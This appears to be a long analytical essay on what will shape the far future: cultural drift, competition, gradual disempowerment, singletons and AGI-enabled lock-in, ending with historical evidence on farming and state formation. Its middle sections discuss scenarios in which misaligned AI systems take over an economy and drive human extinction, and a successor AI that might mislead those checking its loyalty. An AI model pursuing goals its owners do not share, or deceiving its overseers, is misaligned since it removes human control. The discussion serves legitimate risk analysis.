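Hanson expects selection to shape the future in the long run, but since 2024 he has argued that culture is drifting out of selection's control and that this is dangerous. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, which outlines a talk he gave that year, starts from the biological claim that evolution between species matters more for adaptation than evolution within them. Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. A norm that everyone in a society shares is hard to test inside that society, since nobody there lives differently. Testing it requires other societies with different norms, and some of those societies have to do badly.

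Cultures now vary less and fail less often. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson's description of how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single dominant elite culture across the world. Health, wealth and peace mean that cultures rarely die, yet the environment changes fast, and societies most admire activists who push for large cultural changes that have little to do with adaptive pressures. Differences in fertility are the main selection pressure left, and they take centuries to have much effect.

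A simple model, not taken from Hanson, shows how much it might matter if selection is weak. Let z be a culture's distance from the most adaptive norm. In each generation, random change adds a step with mean 0 and variance 1, while selection removes a fraction s of the existing distance. The variance of z then settles at 1/(1 − (1 − s)²). A typical culture is about 2.3 steps from the most adaptive norm when s = 0.1, and about 22 steps when s = 0.001. Selection still operates in the second case, but it explains little about where any particular culture is.

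Critics doubt that falling fertility, the most prominent example of a maladaptive trend, is maladaptive. Having few children is a disadvantage only against rivals who have more. If all societies have fewer children and merge into one, such rivals might not exist. Present birth rates also do not make extinction likely any time soon. Hanson can answer that rivals might grow up inside the global culture. His *Our Big Oops* describes groups that keep doubling until they take over the world, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire in three centuries. As with the Hutterites, this works only if the children stay in the group.

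Some critics also think "drift" is the wrong word, because genetic drift is random, whereas modern culture has moved fairly consistently towards smaller families. Hanson himself has explained several modern trends by rising wealth, which suggests that people are responding to their circumstances. This is a fair objection to the model's random steps, but it doesn't reduce the danger. A steady push of size b away from the most adaptive norm leaves the average culture b/s away from it, so weak selection corrects a consistent trend even less effectively than a random one.

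Others may not mind maladaptive norms if they like living by them. Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages die out, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This is a good answer to people with goals for the far future, but it will not persuade someone who prefers a short, good future to a long, grim one.

Hanson considers cultural drift very hard to fix. One solution would change the conditions of cultural evolution drastically enough for natural selection to drive it again, and the other would require even larger changes to the whole system. A takeover by fertile groups would not solve the problem either, because he expects the winners to build a rich and peaceful monoculture that would also drift. If he is right, culture and selection might alternate as the dominant force over the long run, each for centuries at a time.

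### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

An economy or government run largely by AI systems would still have rules and inherited habits. Jedlička expects early choices about AI to leave "foundational imprints". Developers decide what data to train a system on and what it must refuse to do, and its successors may inherit the results, much as later railways inherited the gauge of earlier ones.

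The AI researcher Andrew Critch goes further and asks whether some outcomes might occur whichever AI systems people build. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch 2021) describes processes that tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. Talking the whole group out of going may even be easier than keeping one friend away from the restaurant.

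His main scenario is the Production Web, which has three versions that all end in human extinction. In the first, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction and machinery, until they need nothing from outside. They sell people goods so cheaply that nobody can easily show a court any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In the third, banks automate too and governments demand better reports, but countries with loose rules boom, and strict countries either relax their rules or lose significance.

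Critch attributes this to a control loop in which competitive pressure replaces slow ways of producing things with faster ones, whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave input on the concept, adds that roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain path-dependent outcomes of this kind better than particular firms do. An explanation based on agents suggests giving every agent a strong preference against marginalising people, while one based on the control loop suggests reducing the competitive pressure and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to interact. Critch considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

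The Production Web scenario depends heavily on the agents' goals, because competition alone explains why companies automate but not why the automated companies stop serving their owners. A company whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully, join the same web and produce just as much. It could then spend the profits on whatever the shareholders wanted, which would presumably include preserving the oxygen they need to survive. The companies in the scenario are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their owners do not share, because training has left them with opaque objectives that nobody intended.

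### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if developers aligned individual AI systems with their intentions. Their argument starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people now partly because none of them can function without people.

Companies need workers, so they have to pay them, and the workers' spending then influences what the economy produces. If AI systems do the work more cheaply and also decide what to make, people lose both their wages and their influence over what gets made. In culture, people now write most of the songs, news and political arguments, and ideas spread only if people adopt them. Once AI systems produce most of this material and pass much of it among themselves, ideas could spread without benefiting people.

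The state has needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 coins from taxes on wages. If a tenth of the workers go on strike, the government loses 8 coins. If AI companies later supply 95 coins and wage taxes only 5, the same strike costs it half a coin. The government then has much less reason to listen to the strikers, and an automated police force would not refuse orders out of sympathy with them.

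Each loss can make the others worse. Rich AI companies can lobby for laws that favour more automation, and a culture full of AI-generated material may make further delegation seem normal. Governments that no longer rely on taxing wages have less reason to protect them. AI could also give states unprecedented influence over what people believe and do, making it harder for people to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of control would be global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to extinction. They say no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

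Mutual reinforcement could also keep things as they are. The three systems start out serving people, and critics have asked why they should not keep supporting each other in that role. Voters could, for instance, tax AI companies and spend the income on the culture they like. The urn with squared shares is a rough model of this. If people begin with 90% of the influence, reinforcement favours them unless AI systems have an advantage of more than nine to one. A decline would therefore need a strong initial push from something other than the feedback. The collapse in the value of human labour might be strong enough. In that case, the decline could be slow at first and then speed up once people's influence had fallen below the threshold.

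### Would loyal AI delegates stop it?

Many critics think well-aligned AI would let people foresee the process. A board member with a loyal AI delegate could ask it whether a proposed governance structure would still leave the board in charge in ten years. If the delegate said no, the member would vote against the proposal out of self-interest. This would work without a treaty between companies, as long as people who hold power want to keep it.

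Defenders of the argument imagine two competing groups that both tell their AI systems to make them as powerful as possible, but only the second requires that its people remain in charge. The defenders expect the first group to win because its AI systems have fewer constraints, and its people to lose control along the way. Critics answer that loyal AI systems could seek power just as ruthlessly for their owners, who would decide only how to use it in the end. Keeping people alive would also be cheap. One critic estimates that feeding everyone would cost around 1% of the world's output today, and that share would shrink as output grew.

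This dispute depends largely on whether keeping humans in control reduces a group's resources once or keeps slowing its growth. Suppose that two groups start out equal and only the second keeps humans in control. If the second loses a tenth of its resources once and then grows as fast as the first, it keeps about 47% of the total forever. If instead the first group's growth factor is 1% higher at every step, the second falls to 1% of the total after about 460 steps. The share of resources needed to feed people probably becomes negligible over time. Checking that each new generation of AI systems is still loyal could keep slowing growth, especially if every generation is harder to understand than the last.

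Delegates may also be unequal. A citizen might have one modest model while the government runs tens of thousands of better ones, which could persuade the citizen's delegate to give way. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* includes an analogy with monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who argue for them sincerely and can see that other people and organisations are pursuing their own growth and security, but who lack the power to prevent it. Likewise, governments have had clear warnings about climate change for decades and have still done too little. The climate comparison fits ordinary citizens better than presidents and company owners, who would be protecting their own power rather than a shared atmosphere.

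*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the argument only where AI is misaligned or where a few people end up with the power. Its guess is that the remaining scenarios are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing over decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and aligned AI could do better. These are reasonable points against the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but they are less reassuring for anyone outside the small group that keeps it.

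Defenders doubt that even this group would be safe, because formal control can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Critics reply that English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up powers peacefully, but with these precedents in mind. The example therefore shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that the holders of power would overlook the loss. It fits a violent takeover by AI at least as well as a gradual one.

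### Resistance and later models

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their work tend to organise, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. He expects AI to create one bloc that depends on it for a living and another that opposes it. He also doubts that the outcome would be global, since the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, and the United States has largely avoided binding rules. Path dependence then counts against the forecast, because countries that start with different institutions may have different outcomes.

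His own example also suggests a limit to resistance. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Later strikes put pressure on employers who needed the strikers back, and workers would lose that leverage if Kulveit and colleagues are right about the economy. Resistance could succeed if it came early, while companies and armies still depended on people. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

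*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* instead questions the argument's assumption that present institutions are aligned with people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If they are not, remedies that rely on voters or consumers may be weaker than they look, and people have less control left to lose. The essay also describes a model from Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance, Circa 2049* (2026). In this model, human inefficiency leads institutions to delegate more to AI, which causes people's abilities to atrophy and makes resistance increasingly difficult.

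*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the argument as a flowchart, which runs from capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who cannot afford basic necessities. Most of the remedies, such as making sure that people can still meet their needs after losing their jobs, would come late in the sequence. The flowchart is easy to follow, but it omits the feedback between economy, culture and state that distinguishes gradual disempowerment from mass unemployment. Like Sahoo's chain, it describes a possible mechanism without showing that it is already at work. Some researchers have proposed a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much agency people are losing. A useful index would also have to measure how the three systems reinforce one another, since a fall in wages alone would not show whether governments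 were becoming less responsive to workers.

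## The view that one agent or coalition will decide the future

Some writers expect that one agent or coalition will eventually have enough power to stop competition and cultural drift, and that its decisions will shape everything that follows. Competition and drift continue because nobody has that much power. A government with authority over every state could have banned the night shift on the first day, and one that controlled every automated company could decide what the companies make and for whom.

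### Bostrom's singleton

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxes and land allocation. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

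The agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more intelligent than any person. It need not run daily life. A machine might enforce only a few background rules, in a way that people hardly noticed. Their aims could then be as varied as those of people in a liberal democracy today.

A singleton can be decentralised. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, Bostrom would count them together as one agency. He would also count a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself, for example by requiring its followers to favour one another. Suppose that following the code costs a trader 1 coin a day and brings in 5 coins multiplied by the share of traders who follow it. Joining is profitable once more than a fifth of traders have joined, and self-interest can then lead the rest to join. Followers would have to be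 able to spot cheats, and the code would have to be detailed enough to make world society act towards common goals.

In one of the routes to a singleton that Bostrom describes, an agency might gain a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology and use it to stop others from catching up. Whether a small lead is enough depends on how capability grows. If two projects double their capability every year and one is a year ahead, the leader stays twice as capable. But suppose capability speeds up its own growth, so that after t years it equals 1/(10 − t) for the leader and 1/(11 − t) for the follower. The leader is 10% ahead at the start, twice as capable after nine years, and eleven times as capable after 9.9 years. Physical limits would eventually stop this growth, so a decisive lead would have to open up before then.

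Conquest is another route to a singleton, though a dangerous one if the opponents are strong. States might also agree to form one because they need it to solve problems such as arms races. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and Bostrom thinks another catastrophe could speed up such an agreement. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to build, while cryptography might make some kinds harder to build.

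Bostrom considers it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He relies partly on a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international organisations. This trend is fairly weak evidence that nation states will go on to form a singleton. The United Nations had 51 members when it began and now has 193, so the number of states has grown in recent decades along with the number of international bodies. Bands and city-states also had outside enemies to unite against, but a world state would have none.

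### The Choice Transition

A singleton might have no interest in the distant future. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) make that interest a condition in *The Choice Transition*, an essay on the blog Strange Cities. They begin by asking what best explains the world at different times. Ten billion years ago the best explanation would have been physics, with galaxies forming and supernovas producing heavy metals. Ten million years ago it would have been biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago culture and the spread of ideas. The older forces continued to operate throughout, but physics is no longer the best explanation for something like dinosaurs.

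None of these forces involved foresight, so each produced its successor by accident. Early culture involved almost as little foresight as evolution. People copied what seemed to work, which is how they made cheese long before they knew about bacteria. Humans can now plan buildings and vaccination campaigns quite well, but they are much worse at directing change on larger scales. The framers of the American constitution and the creators of the internet achieved much of what they wanted, but both projects also had important consequences that nobody expected.

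The Choice Transition is the point at which deliberate steering gains enough influence over new forces to protect its own position. It requires an agent or coalition that has sufficient power and meets three criteria:

- It is farsighted enough to understand and shape the emergence of new forces.
- It cares significantly about long-term consequences.
- It can coordinate to carry out what it thinks would be good.

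Once this happens, the change might be permanent, because the steerers could see a rival force coming and decide whether to allow it.

Many choosers can meet these criteria together. Suppose the states with night shifts had foreseen where their rivalry would lead, cared about it, and been able to enforce a treaty. They could have kept disagreeing about religion and taxes and made most decisions separately, as long as they cooperated against developments that pushed them all toward outcomes none of them wanted. A liberal democracy with a sufficiently informed electorate could qualify for the same reason. But a dictator who ruled the world and cared only about the next year would head a singleton without bringing about a Choice Transition.

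Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think such a transition is very likely at some point. AI could improve forecasts and make agreement easier. For example, two governments might each give their secrets to AI negotiators, accept the deal they produce, and then delete them. Automation could concentrate power, leaving fewer parties to coordinate. Actors who care about the long term are also more likely to spend resources shaping their successors' preferences. This last reason is itself a selection argument, since it predicts that farsighted actors will leave more successors like themselves.

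They also consider how AI could prevent the transition. Competition between AI-run companies might become so fierce that none could afford to spend anything on broader values. They tentatively answer that such companies would still act on behalf of owners, who could see the wider picture and make an agreement. However, this requires the owners to still be in charge, which proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument dispute.

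One reader of the essay objected that the steerers would have to control all competition forever. This would include competition between ideas in their own decision-making, because learning anything means trying out variants and keeping what works. That requirement seems too strong, since a government could permit useful contests, such as elections, while suppressing the ones that threaten it. But it would still have to recognise every threatening contest in time, and over millions of years even a very small error rate would be too high.

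### How lock-in could work

Whoever steers the future will also die, and their heirs may want something else. Lock-in is a state in which some values or rules stay in force for a very long time and are very hard to dislodge. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called lock-in a weak point of his case and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues in more detail that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can, would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly. It also argues that AGI-based institutions could then competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

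The storage part is the easiest to check. Suppose an AI system that embodies the values takes up ten trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up about ten million errors a year. With nine copies, compared once a year and corrected to match the majority, an error survives only if at least five copies have the same bit wrong in the same year. The probability of that is about 126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ per bit per year, so the chance of even one lasting error anywhere in the file is about one in 800 million over a million years, and one in 800 over a trillion. This assumes that the copies fail independently. Keeping extra copies offers no protection against a war that destroys them all or an official who is allowed to edit them all.

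A perfectly preserved constitution has no effect unless someone enforces it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could do this. It would train an AGI whose goal was to enforce the constitution, and would make every military and police robot obey it. As the AI systems in charge learned new things, the government would reload the stored original AGI to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

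Checking against the original matters because small changes add up. Inspectors who notice only differences larger than one unit, and who compare each generation only with its parent, could miss a drift of nearly a hundred units over a hundred generations. They would notice any drift larger than one unit if they compared each generation with the original.

Rulers who do not die would remove another source of change. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), argued that how long totalitarian states last depends mainly on succession. They need capable successors, but while freer countries exist, they have to expose those successors to outside influences or fall behind. He therefore feared technology that solves the problem of succession, and any move towards world government. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the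 army with copies of himself. A regime could also design each new generation to approve of it, and would then hardly need surveillance, because its citizens would not want to rebel.

Events outside the regime's control could still upset these plans, but MacAskill expects fewer of them. Invention would slow as people ran out of things to discover, and better forecasting would prevent many mistakes. Rivals might disappear, or they might remain but be unable to conquer one another if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Star systems could be this easy to defend, in which case whoever claimed or bought them first might hold them indefinitely. The original division would then shape the rest of history without any single ruler.

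A regime would not need all of this at the start. It could use ten secure years to prepare for the next twenty, and those to prepare for the next forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first ten years and halves with each later period. About 81% of such regimes would then never lose power. If the chance stays at 10% per period, about 17% would survive seventeen periods, or 1.3 million years, but all would eventually fall. With a constant risk of 1% per year, half would be gone after 69 years.

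MacAskill treats lock-in as uncertain. He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks the risk would rise with time. He believes people like the idea of governing by consensus because their forager ancestors did so, but forager institutions were too small to show the main obstacle, the tendency of complex governing structures to decay. A world government strong enough to manage competition would probably also forbid interstellar colonisation, because distant colonies could become competitors. It would then decay slowly, and civilisation would eventually collapse with it, with no settlements elsewhere to carry on.

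Hanson gives his evidence in *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias. Programmers change large software systems piecemeal as users and hardware change, so parts that were separate come to depend on one another. Each further change takes more work, until someone discards the system and writes a new one. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way. A code of a hundred rules has 4,950 pairs that could conflict. Reform can help, as when the emperor Justinian simplified Roman law, but he thinks reforming software gives only temporary relief. He adds that older firms grow more slowly, that industries with very few firms innovate less, and that empires have consistently risen and fallen.

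Bostrom shares part of this worry. When one state stagnates, others can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and reformers can copy a neighbour that does better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it in these ways. He suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain different societies within itself. Hanson asks whether a very simple and modular world government would be safe from rot, but does not answer.

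### Would a locked-in government decay?

Hanson's best example, software, also shows how lock-in might avoid his objection. Software becomes tangled because people keep altering it to suit a changing world, but a copy that nobody alters stays the same. Officials could store such a copy of an AGI and use it to replace any version that had become unreliable. If invention eventually ended, the software would also no longer need altering. So the mechanisms of lock-in are most convincing for a society that has already discovered almost everything, and Hanson's objection is strongest before then.

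During that period, a government enforcer that never learned would soon fail to understand the weapons and arguments it had to judge, but the values of one that kept learning might drift. Restoring the original version solves this only if that version can understand its successors. An AGI from 2100 might find it very difficult to tell whether a far more capable system from 2300 was still loyal, particularly if the newer system had a reason to mislead it.

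Some of Hanson's other evidence supports stagnation better than collapse. He says the rate at which firms die does not seem to depend on their age. Slower growth is dangerous for a firm because rivals can take its customers, but a world government would have no rivals, so it might stagnate for a very long time without losing power. Empires did fall, but they had neighbours and mortal rulers, and lock-in would remove both. Hanson can reply that some decay does harm even without rivals. If a government's rules became so tangled that nobody could repair the food supply, people would starve. AI administrators could keep track of more rules than lawyers can, though they might also write many more.

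The claim about colonisation depends on the claim about decay. Hanson is right that a world government would have good reason to keep everyone at home if it could not keep control of distant officials, or if its enforcers drifted. With reliable lock-in, it could instead send copies of the AGI that enforces its constitution. MacAskill thinks that small, very fast spacecraft could carry an AGI and robots to other stars, where they could build an industrial base and receive further instructions by radio. The energy needed to reach every star system in the Milky Way, and other galaxies too, would probably amount to minutes or hours of the sun's output. If this is possible, the government could expand without creating competitors.

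In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson decides he had missed the most worrying case, a world government that works well but has bad goals. He considers futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and use betting markets to predict which policies will achieve them. A futarchy with the goals of lasting as long as possible and pleasing its residents might prevent rivals from arising while cultural drift caused its comfortable population to shrink towards extinction. Hanson has long thought a world government fairly likely eventually, so he disagrees with Bostrom more about how it would end than about whether one will form. Even a government that banned space travel and then collapsed would have decided the future, though without achieving its goals.

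### Would the controller know what it wants?

An agent or coalition needs fairly definite preferences, as well as lasting power, to get the future it wants. The EA Forum's entry on singletons counts humanity as one only if it behaves "roughly like a coherent agent". *The Choice Transition* suggests that a singleton without long-term preferences might slowly give up control. It also says that a centralised power needs internal coherence to steer effectively.

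Accurate copying does not produce this coherence. If a ruler prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, perfect copies of him will have the same circular preferences. Even copies with consistent preferences can conflict. Suppose that what Stalin wanted most was to rule personally. Ten thousand copies of him would then have incompatible aims, since each would want to be the one in charge. The regime would be much more stable if he cared mainly about communism, or about the survival of his type of mind. Hanson is therefore sceptical of forecasts in which a single AGI has no internal conflicts. Whether advanced AI would tend towards consistent preferences, and whether several agents could bargain their way into acting as one, are separate questions.

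Self-modification might let a ruler create the stability this view requires. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party loyalist could make her loyalty irrevocable. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep that wish. But people would make these choices with the preferences they already had, so someone who is devout after a funeral and doubtful a month later could fix either attitude permanently, depending on when they had access to the technology.

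A written constitution can also leave its enforcer without a definite goal. In 1791 Hamilton argued that the American constitution allowed Congress to create a national bank, and Madison argued that it did not. Yet in 1816, as president, Madison signed the charter of a second one. Stored copies of the two founders would therefore have given different answers, and Madison's would have depended on when his copy was made. An AGI could apply one reading consistently, but it would still meet cases that its constitution did not cover. If a citizen makes a thousand copies of himself, a rule of one vote per person does not settle whether each copy gets a vote. The AGI would have to decide, and its decision could change who wins every later election.

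## What the historical record supports

Competition, inherited rules or somebody's decision can explain almost any change in the past. The most useful cases are those where these explanations predict different things, as with night shifts, which give each state that adopts them an advantage but leave all the states worse off. Farming may have been another such practice.

### The spread of farming

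People domesticated plants and animals independently in about a dozen regions after the last Ice Age, as Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) note in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. Because farming began separately in so many places, its success is unlikely to have been due to one accident. Assadi uses farming as his main historical example of competition overriding choice. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Assadi adds that early farmers were less healthy than foragers, so most people would probably not have chosen this result.

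There is strong evidence that populations grew faster after they took up farming. The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel compared cemeteries from before and after farming arrived, and found that the share of skeletons aged 5 to 19 rose from roughly 20% to 30%. This points to higher birth rates, because a growing population has a larger share of young people and so buries more of them. If the number of farmers grew even 1% a year faster than the rest of the population, they would have gone from a tiny minority to half of the total within five centuries.

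Growth also helps explain how fast farming moved. In a model by the statistician Ronald Fisher, a growing population whose members move at random advances at a speed of

v = 2√(rD),

where r is the growth rate and D measures how far people move. Suppose farmers multiply by 1% a year and typically settle 50 km from their birthplace, with 25 years to a generation. Then D is 25 square kilometres a year and v is 1 km a year, which is close to the average speed that archaeologists infer from radiocarbon dates across Europe. However, foragers copying their neighbours could have produced a similar speed.

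Ancient DNA helps to show whether farming spread by migration or by copying. Most of the ancestry of Europe's early farmers came from Anatolia, and in Britain incoming farmers largely replaced the local foragers. In central Anatolia, the first farmers descended mainly from foragers who already lived there. Early farmers in the Levant and in the Zagros mountains of Iran also differed genetically from one another, so farming seems to have spread between peoples in the Near East without one people replacing the rest. DNA shows whose descendants survived, but not whether the others died from violence or disease or had fewer children.

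The evidence on health is less certain. Most of the skeletal studies that Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected from around the world in 1984 showed more disease and malnutrition after the change to farming. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights their genes predicted, and found that early farmers fell short by an average of 3.8 cm more than earlier foragers did. But an infection that kills quickly leaves no mark on the skeleton, so a population with more damaged bones may contain more people who survived illness. The height result partly avoids this problem, and farming probably worsened health in many places.

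The economist Samuel Bowles estimated in 2011 that the first cereal growers got no more food per hour of work than foragers, and probably less. Individual families may still have had good reasons to farm, because a field could feed a family whose neighbours had already hunted out the valley. Once that family had cleared its land, the remaining foragers had less room. Farming could therefore have spread through each family's sensible decisions, without anyone intending it to replace foraging.

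Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he acknowledges that no early farmers left memoirs explaining their decisions, and calls his account a plausible big picture. He also says he cares more about whether people could choose at all than about whether they would have liked the result. His definition of an evolutionary future still requires that almost no one would have chosen the outcome, and the case that farming meets this condition depends on the health evidence.

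### How fast groups replace one another

Farming helped families as well as whole societies, but some customs, such as a duty to defend the group, leave the people who follow them worse off while helping their group survive. These customs can spread if groups that have them replace groups that do not. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used anthropologists' records from New Guinea to measure how often such replacement happened.

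Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* summarises other researchers' figures on how often New Guinea clans disappeared. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. The rate was 18% among the Mae Enga, where one anthropologist estimated that war killed 35% of men. Typically a clan lost a war and its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans, so a clan could disappear while most of its people survived.

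Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that a single custom would need about 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that a custom protects clans completely, that a fraction e of the other clans disappears in each generation, and that copies of surviving clans replace them. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. At the median extinction rate, the custom goes from 1% of clans to half in about 25 generations, or 630 years. At the highest rate it takes about 300 years, and at the lowest about 7,100. A custom that gave only partial protection would take longer. Boyd and Richerson later showed that a custom can spread much faster if people copy successful neighbours without waiting for their own group to fail.

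Intense warfare can produce little selection between cultures, as it did in New Guinea. The island has more than a thousand languages, so whole language groups must rarely have disappeared. Most fighting was between clans that spoke the same language and shared many customs, so when one clan replaced another, the culture changed little. Turchin thinks mountains and forest kept warfare small in scale. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, speakers of Iranian languages gave way to Turkic and Mongolic nomads, and Russians later spread east along its northern edge.

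### War and the growth of states

Turchin's work on states tests whether larger-scale warfare produces larger societies. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) did this by simulating Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The simulation divided the map into squares 100 km wide and began with a small independent society in each farming square. Societies attacked their neighbours, and winners took land and sometimes imposed their institutions on the losers. Institutions that held large societies together were burdensome to maintain, so societies tended to lose them unless war favoured societies that had them. Chariots, cavalry and other military technologies spread from the steppe, and rugged land was easier to defend.

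The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared, but only 16% without the spread of military technology. Part of its success therefore came from the steppe origin of mounted warfare, a historical fact that the researchers supplied. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett 2022) presents a later model in which nomads with cavalry put pressure on farming states, but compares it with the same historical map data.

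Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) later ran a statistical test on a wider sample in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used Seshat, a databank that codes features of past societies, to study 373 societies in 35 areas across all the inhabited continents between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. They measured each society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies and the sophistication of its government. They then tried more than 100,000 combinations to find which of 17 factors best predicted these measures a century later.

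The best predictors of larger or more complex societies were measures of farming and war: more productive agriculture, a longer history of farming, more advanced weapons and armour, and the arrival of iron and cavalry. Irrigation, markets, roads and other public works did not consistently improve the predictions. Neither did reliance on grain, which weakens another explanation for New Guinea's lack of states, that rulers there could not easily tax root crops.

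For social size, Turchin and colleagues estimated the equation

S_next = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16W.

The model predicts a society's size a century later from its current size, its farm yield, the number of years since people there began farming, and its military technology, which is scored from 0 without iron or cavalry to 2 with both. Size is also a score, and each point means a tenfold increase. With a yield of 1 tonne per hectare and 4,000 years of farming, the size score settles near 4.7 before iron and cavalry arrive and near 6.1 afterwards, which makes the typical society about 25 times larger. Two-thirds of that rise in score happens in the first four centuries. In the historical record, empires of around 3 million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry reached a region.

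The full models explained about 90% of the variation, much of it because a large state is usually still large a century later. Without terms for a society's own past, the models still fit well, explaining between 58% and 71%. Farming alone was also not enough to produce large states. Of 88 regions where it was common by 500 BCE, 23% had produced no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres by 1500 CE.

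Many critics distrust the databank. An earlier Seshat study claimed that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Beheim, Willard and colleagues (2021) showed that the researchers had recorded the belief as absent wherever data were missing, which was 61% of the data points on such gods. The result reversed when the critics used only the observed data, and the researchers retracted the study. The Seshat team later published a corrected analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and maintained that the main findings had not changed significantly. Historians and archaeologists including Ashtari, Muthukrishna and Spicer (2020), in *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, also objected to how the team turned historical evidence into numbers.

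The 2022 tests filled gaps in the data with several plausible values and repeated the analysis. This is a much better method than treating missing values as absences, though the results still depend on how the coders read the sources. Independent checks are also scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviews 127 works in this field and reports that Turchin was an author of 34.6% of them. It also reports that several scholars who responded to his latest book in 2026 question whether such patterns establish causes. Two of these scholars, Gary Feinman and Nikolay Kradin, co-authored the 2022 tests.

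Even if the causal claim is right, it does not show that states grew through selection. Chinese rulers went to great lengths to buy horses for their cavalry, and Kamehameha I used Western weapons to unite the Hawaiian islands soon after they became available. These rulers seem to have understood their situation and acted on it. War could have enlarged states through conquest, imitation or planning, and any of these would produce the same equation. The results support rivalry between societies, rather than the demand for public works, as the main cause, but they cannot distinguish blind selection from rational responses to rivals.

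Some historical evidence also supports the institutional view. In *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) found that large societies developed more often where people had farmed for longer, but not more often where the land was naturally better suited to farming. They suggest that a longer history of farming gave norms and institutions more time to develop. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, societies have grown more complex more often than they have become simpler, but many shrank because they failed to develop institutions that could control a larger area.

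### A forced-labour boundary in Peru

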